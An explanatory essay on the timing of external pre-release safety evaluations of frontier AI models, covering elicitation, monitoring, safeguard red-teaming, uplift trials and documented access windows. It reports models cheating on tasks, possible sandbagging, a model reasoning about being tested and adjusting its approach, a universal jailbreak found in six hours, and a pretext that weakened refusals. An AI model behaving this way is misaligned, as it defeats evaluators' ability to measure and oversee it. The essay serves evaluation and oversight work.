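AISI tested GPT-5.5 with limits of 50 million tokens on short cyber tasks and 100 million on cyber ranges, and scores were still rising at those limits, according to OpenAI's system card. The model finished "The Last Ones" in 1 of 10 attempts, and would probably finish it more often with more tokens.

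METR also tried GPT-5.1-Codex-Max with OpenAI's own scaffold, Codex. The time horizon was under an hour, compared with 2 hours 42 minutes on METR's scaffold. But METR's infrastructure couldn't run Codex on exactly the same tasks, so the comparison was rough. Engineers could fix a problem like this before the new model is available, using an older one.

Sandbagging, where a model deliberately underperforms, is harder to rule out. METR's tests of GPT-5 included no rigorous countermeasures, according to OpenAI's GPT-5 system card. METR expects more capable models may need stronger elicitation through fine-tuning. Staff can write the training examples in advance, but fine-tuning requires the new model and the developer's permission.

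Outside evaluators may not have the equipment for this fine-tuning. When OpenAI released its open-weight gpt-oss models, it did the fine-tuning itself to estimate the worst an attacker could achieve, and outside experts reviewed its methods and results. OpenAI says the experts' advice changed the final training process. The review still took several weeks, and the experts had to rely on OpenAI's own runs.

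### Runs that computing power can't shorten

An agent chooses each step after seeing the result of the last one, so an evaluator can't split a single run across many machines. If there are *N* runs of equal length *ℓ* and *m* can go at once, then

total time = (*N* ÷ *m*, rounded up) × *ℓ*

If there are 42 runs of ten hours each, running 21 at a time takes 20 hours and running all 42 at once takes ten. Using a hundred machines would still take ten hours.

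Runs are getting longer. OpenAI had GPT-5.5 search for flaws in widely used software for several days at a time. If a three-day run crashes just before the end and can't resume, the evaluator needs six days to get one result. It makes sense to start the longest runs first and save their progress regularly.

METR's test of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max is a public example of how quickly a team can rerun prepared tests. METR received an early checkpoint on 4 November 2025 and another on 7 November, and learned on 11 November that the later one was final. The next day it learned that a bug might have affected that checkpoint and that it should ideally repeat its evaluations.

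METR sent OpenAI a preliminary report on 14 November. The results in its published report date from after the bug notice, except where the report clearly refers to an early checkpoint. Some may have come after 14 November, since METR kept working after it sent the preliminary report. But it apparently repeated most of the main measurement in about two days, which a team still writing its scoring code couldn't have done.

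### Reading transcripts

AI monitors can greatly reduce the amount people have to read. METR used a monitor based on GPT-5 to check 385 of the runs for cheating. It flagged 27, and staff who read those confirmed cheating in 14. At half an hour per transcript, reading all 385 would take about 190 hours, while reading the 27 flagged transcripts would take under 14 hours.

Marking those 14 runs as failures lowered the time horizon from about 3 hours 48 minutes to 2 hours 45 minutes. The monitor had caught 95% of known cheating by other models, so it probably missed at most one case, provided the new model cheated in similar ways.

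Someone should also read a random sample of the runs that the monitor didn't flag. If a reviewer reads *n* of them and finds no cheating, the 95% upper confidence limit on the rate of cheating among unflagged runs is about 3 ÷ *n*, or 5% for 60 runs.

Manual reading can also find behavior the monitor wasn't set up to detect. A monitor checked 789 GPT-5 runs for METR and found no clear evidence of sandbagging. When staff read some of the transcripts, they saw that the model sometimes reasoned about being tested and changed its approach to suit the kind of test.

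Evaluators also need to read the refusals. SecureBio found that GPT-5.5 sometimes said it couldn't help with a protein-design task and then partly completed it. On one planning task, every run contained a refusal, but the model still earned marks. A grader that gave every refusal a zero would have missed this work.

### Repairing tests that the new model breaks

A new model often reveals faults in the evaluation that no rehearsal found, and there may be no time to repair them all. The evaluator can instead calculate the result under several assumptions and check whether the conclusion changes.

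For GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, METR staff read many failed runs from an earlier checkpoint and identified seven problematic tasks, which were ambiguous or assumed abilities the agent didn't have. Removing them raised the time horizon by 28%, to 3 hours 28 minutes. Also counting cheating as success raised it to about 5 hours 15 minutes, with an interval of 2 to 17.4 hours. METR still considered that far from concerning.

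METR points out that looking only at failures biases the result upward, because successes may also come from faulty tasks. This bias is acceptable when the aim is to see how dangerous the model could be, but the result would be misleading as a best estimate.

The same approach failed for GPT-5.6 Sol. When METR dropped the runs in which the model cheated, it had no data left for several informative long tasks. Recalculating couldn't replace the missing data, so METR would have had to repair the tasks and run them again. The people who built a task can usually repair it fastest, so they should keep some time free during the review window.

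### Attacks on the final safeguards

Skilled attackers can find a serious weakness quickly. AISI's experts needed six hours to develop a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5, a single method that got past its safeguards on every malicious cyber request OpenAI had supplied. OpenAI then changed the safeguards several times, but AISI couldn't check whether the final ones worked because the version OpenAI provided had a configuration problem.

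OpenAI says its final version blocked every verified high-severity cyber jailbreak from its other external red-teaming campaigns, but a determined attacker would try new ones.

Repairs and repeat attacks therefore take up most of the time. If each round of attacks takes *a* days, each repair takes *f* days and the developer makes *k* repairs, then

total time = (*k* + 1) × *a* + *k* × *f*

Three two-day rounds of attacks and two three-day repairs take 12 days in total. Doubling the number of attackers might shorten each round to one day, but the work would still take nine days because the developer needs six for repairs.

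Automated attacks benefit much more from computing power. According to its system card, OpenAI spent the equivalent of over 700,000 hours on an Nvidia A100 chip searching for universal jailbreaks in its GPT-5.6 models. That would take 1,000 such chips about 29 days, or 10,000 chips about three days. Few outside evaluators could afford this, but they could ask to see the results.

Some safeguard results arrive after the first release. According to its *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report*, SecureBio tested the biology safeguards only after OpenAI had released the model to a limited group on 26 June 2026. The model refused 66% of high-risk prompts, whereas the best models refuse over 90%. OpenAI could still use that result when deciding on a wider release.

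### Uplift trials

Hong and colleagues (2026) ran a randomized trial with 153 novices in a laboratory from June to August 2025. They found that 5.2% of participants with AI help completed the core sequence of tasks, compared with 6.6% of those without it.

These percentages correspond to four people out of 77 and five out of 76, so the trial provides little evidence about small or moderate effects. The 95% interval for the difference runs from about 10 percentage points worse with AI to 7 points better. The trial might have produced this result even if AI help doubled the completion rate. To have an 80% chance of detecting a doubling from 6.6%, it would have needed about 320 people in each group, more than four times as many as took part.

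A team planning such a trial can do much of the work before it has the model:

- write and register the protocol, and get ethics approval
- book the laboratory and buy materials
- recruit and screen participants, and give them safety training
- rehearse the tasks and scoring with an older model

The sessions can't start until the model is available. More laboratory space would let more people take part at once, but each person would still need as long to learn the techniques, and the cells wouldn't grow any faster.

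The group without AI doesn't need the new model, so the team could run that group's sessions early and halve the laboratory work during the window. But then the team couldn't randomly assign people to the two groups over the same period, and a change of instructor or a better batch of materials might look like an effect of the model.

Hong and colleagues published their results in February 2026, about six months after the last sessions. At the pace Epoch AI has measured, three or four new models would have taken the lead in that time. The trial can still help evaluators interpret later question scores, because it shows how much practical help novices got from models of known ability.

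An evaluator who needs an answer within weeks can run a smaller trial on an earlier checkpoint, as Anthropic did for Claude Opus 4.6, or ask experts for their judgement. OpenAI invited specialists to try their own biology scenarios on a helpful-only version of GPT-5 and score how useful it would be to an expert and to a novice. Asking experts takes far less time than running a trial, but they may misjudge what would confuse a beginner.

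### Interpretation and decision

Evaluators need some information that test results don't provide. METR sent OpenAI a list of questions about GPT-5.1-Codex-Max on 5 November, the day after it first got access. It asked, for example, whether OpenAI had trained the model in ways that might make the results misleading. OpenAI answered the most important questions five days later.

An evaluator can send such questions before access begins and ask the developer to update the answers when the model is final. For GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI updated its answers to an earlier METR questionnaire. METR hadn't independently verified the answers about GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, so its conclusions were only as reliable as OpenAI's statements.

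Evaluators can also use forecasts to prepare for the next assessment. METR deliberately forecast high for OpenAI's models, predicting a time horizon of 13 hours 25 minutes by April 2026, and judged that other reasonable methods would mostly give less than 20 hours. It considered even a 20-hour horizon too short for a model to pose the two dangers it was studying, so a later model that fit the trend would need less investigation.

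Such forecasts can go out of date quickly. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview had a time horizon of at least 16 hours by March 2026. Mythos Preview isn't an OpenAI model, so this result didn't disprove the forecast, but it suggests that a six-month margin can be small.

Adding staff barely shortens this stage, because a few people have to weigh all the evidence together. The developer also needs time to act on what they conclude. If the results arrive the evening before a release, the developer's only realistic choices may be to release the model or cancel at the last minute.

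### Documented windows

Evaluators and developers have published dates for only some assessments. For seven of the models below, the times come from miclchen's AI-assisted compilation. A dash means the source gives no specific limitation.

| Model and release | Evaluator | Time reported | Limitation | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1-preview, September 2024 | METR | 6 days | Couldn't confidently set an upper limit on its abilities | miclchen; METR |
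| GPT-4.5, February 2025 | METR | 7 days | Tested an earlier checkpoint | miclchen |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, February 2025 | METR | About a week for most of the work | — | miclchen |
| o3, April 2025 | METR | 15 days, or three weeks | — | miclchen |
| GPT-5, August 2025 | METR | 3 weeks | No rigorous countermeasures against sandbagging | OpenAI |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, September 2025 | AISI | Less than a week | Tested an early snapshot | miclchen |
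| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, November 2025 | METR | 2 weeks | Couldn't compare scaffolds on the same tasks | METR |
| Claude Opus 4.5, November 2025 | AISI | 8 days | — | miclchen |
| Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | AISI | 3 working days | — | miclchen |
| GPT-5.5, April 2026 | SecureBio | 8 days | No systematic jailbreak testing; many refusals on agent tasks | SecureBio |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, June 2026 | METR | No dates given | No robust time horizon | METR |
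| GPT-5.6 Sol, June 2026 | SecureBio | No dates given | Tested biology safeguards only after the limited release | SecureBio |

The two figures for o3 come from OpenAI and METR. They agree if OpenAI was counting working days.

None of the dated access windows reaches the 20 business days in Europe's Code of Practice. The longest were three weeks, or about 15 business days. AISI had three working days with Claude Opus 4.6, and Apollo Research declined to give a formal assessment during the same period.

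Some windows are longer, according to a Future of Life Institute comparison that relies largely on companies' survey answers. The longest continuous access OpenAI gave an outside evaluator was two to three weeks. Google DeepMind's longest was three to five weeks, and xAI's was more than five. Google DeepMind and xAI didn't name their evaluators, so outsiders can't easily check what those evaluators did with the time.

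### How much more preparation could have saved

METR and SecureBio mostly used tests they already had, so there was little test-building left that they could have done before the access window. More preparation would mainly have given them better results in the same number of days.

METR could in principle have repaired its seven problematic tasks before it evaluated GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. Removing them changed that model's time horizon by the same percentage as GPT-5's, so they were already distorting results three months earlier. METR could also have adapted Codex to its task set. Sending its questions to OpenAI earlier would have helped, but it might not have saved any time, because the runs were going on at the same time.

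Several limitations came from the version of the model the evaluator received. SecureBio tested GPT-5.5 with OpenAI's external filters switched off, but the model itself still refused many tasks. OpenAI gave AISI and its American counterpart a version that refused less often. A similar version would probably have helped SecureBio more than a few more days with the model.

SecureBio's test of GPT-5.6 Sol supports this. The launch version refused outright to design genetic sequences that evade DNA suppliers' screening. The helpful-only version found a known but inconvenient way past one commercial screening system in most attempts.

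The version that evaluators need can also arrive late. The normal version of GPT-5 refused every prompt in SecureBio's agent tests, so those results depended entirely on a helpful-only version. OpenAI's table lists 13 July for the normal version and 26 July for the helpful-only one. An access agreement could require the developer to provide both on the first day.

AISI's problem with GPT-5.5's safeguards might have been preventable too. OpenAI and AISI could have agreed on a few test prompts that the final safeguards should block, and AISI could have sent them as soon as access began. If the safeguards hadn't blocked them, OpenAI might have had time to fix the configuration.

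### What a short window can support

About two weeks seems enough to confirm that a model is a modest improvement on one an evaluator already knows well, if both are far below the danger threshold. METR's assessment of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max was of this kind. Charnock and colleagues likewise suggest that basic access might suit minor updates and low-risk models.

Evaluating a model close to a threshold takes more time, because a little more elicitation could change the conclusion. The safeguards may also need several rounds of attack and repair, and even 20 working days would be tight for all of this.

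An evaluator with little time can concentrate on a few results. The Frontier Model Forum says that outside assessors usually repeat only tests whose results are surprising, critical to safety or close to a threshold, and that repeating everything takes substantial time and computing power. It also says reviews of a developer's methods are most valuable early, so assessors can do much of that work before the model exists.

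### A comparison with pandemic vaccines

European regulators have tried reviewing a product before its final form exists. Manufacturers developed "mock-up" flu vaccines against strains that might cause a pandemic, such as H5N1 bird flu, and regulators assessed the production method and clinical data in advance. When a pandemic began, the manufacturer would replace the strain with the one causing the pandemic and submit additional data.

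The World Health Organization declared the H1N1 pandemic on 11 June 2009. On 29 September, 110 days later, the European Commission authorised Focetria and Pandemrix for the new strain. It had approved their mock-up versions in 2007 and 2008. A standard European review alone can take up to 210 days, not counting pauses, while the 110 days also included producing and testing the new vaccines. The preparation therefore probably saved months, though the work specific to the new strain could not be done in advance.

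A new flu vaccine resembles its mock-up much more closely than a new AI model resembles its predecessor. The manufacturer changes the strain and keeps almost everything else the same. An AI developer may change the training data, training methods and tools at once, and the new model may be better at recognising when it is being tested. The regulators could also refuse to authorise a vaccine, whereas most AI evaluators can only advise.

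Even with such a close resemblance, the advance review didn't reveal every harm. In August 2010, Sweden and Finland reported cases of narcolepsy, a sleep disorder, in children and teenagers who had received Pandemrix, and studies later confirmed a link. The effect was too rare for the earlier trials to detect, so regulators could find it only by monitoring people after vaccination. AI evaluators should also expect some problems to appear only after release.

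### Could preparation lead to shorter windows?

Ready-made tests may give developers a reason to grant less time. Europe's 20 business days include time to design the tests, so a developer could argue that a team with finished tests needs only 10. Longer windows also cost developers money. Charnock and colleagues note that staff have to oversee the evaluation and that the release may slip.

The documented testing windows neither confirm this nor rule it out. METR already had its task suites when it tested o1-preview, yet its time with OpenAI's models rose from six days to three weeks over the following year, then fell to two weeks. AISI's time with Anthropic's models rose from under a week to eight days, then fell to three working days. Release schedules could explain all these changes.

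If the window stays the same length, evaluators can spend the time they save by preparing early on elicitation and unplanned probing. METR's reports on GPT-5 and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max are encouraging because, with its main suite ready, METR could also study the models' reasoning, read failed runs and question OpenAI about training.

SecureBio's experience with GPT-5.5 is less encouraging. In a window containing six weekdays, three experts spent a total of about 22 hours in open-ended conversation with the model, or about 15% of their hours if all three had worked full time. They still learned things the question sets couldn't show. For example, giving the model a harmless-sounding reason sometimes weakened its refusal. Even with prepared tests, little of the available time may go to exploration unless the evaluator reserves it.

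A developer could shorten the window, but arriving unprepared wouldn't protect an evaluator from that. A team with no tests can also be given only six days, and it would learn almost nothing in them. It is better to prepare fully and negotiate over tasks instead of days. The agreement could specify five days of elicitation, two rounds of repairs to the safeguards and 40 hours of unplanned probing, with any time saved going to more of the same work. If the developer then cuts the window, the evaluator can report which work it had to drop.

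### A reviewer's checklist

Someone judging a completed assessment can use these questions to decide whether the window was long enough:

- How many working days did the evaluator have with the version that the developer released? Time with earlier checkpoints should count separately.
- Did the evaluator have a helpful-only version for capability tests and the final safeguards for attacks?
- Were scores still rising when the model ran out of tokens, or when staff stopped improving the scaffold?
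- What share of runs involved refusals, cheating or broken tasks, and does the conclusion survive if those runs count differently?
- How many transcripts did people read, and did they include some that no monitor had flagged?
- Did anyone attack the safeguards again after the last repair?
- How many hours went to unplanned probing?
- Which planned tests did the evaluator drop or leave unfinished?
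- Did the results reach the people making the decision while they could still delay the release?

A report that omits some of these answers may still be enough for a small update that scores far below every threshold. If the model scored just below a threshold, or the evaluator never tested the final safeguards, the reviewer should treat the question as open and ask for more time or a restricted release.
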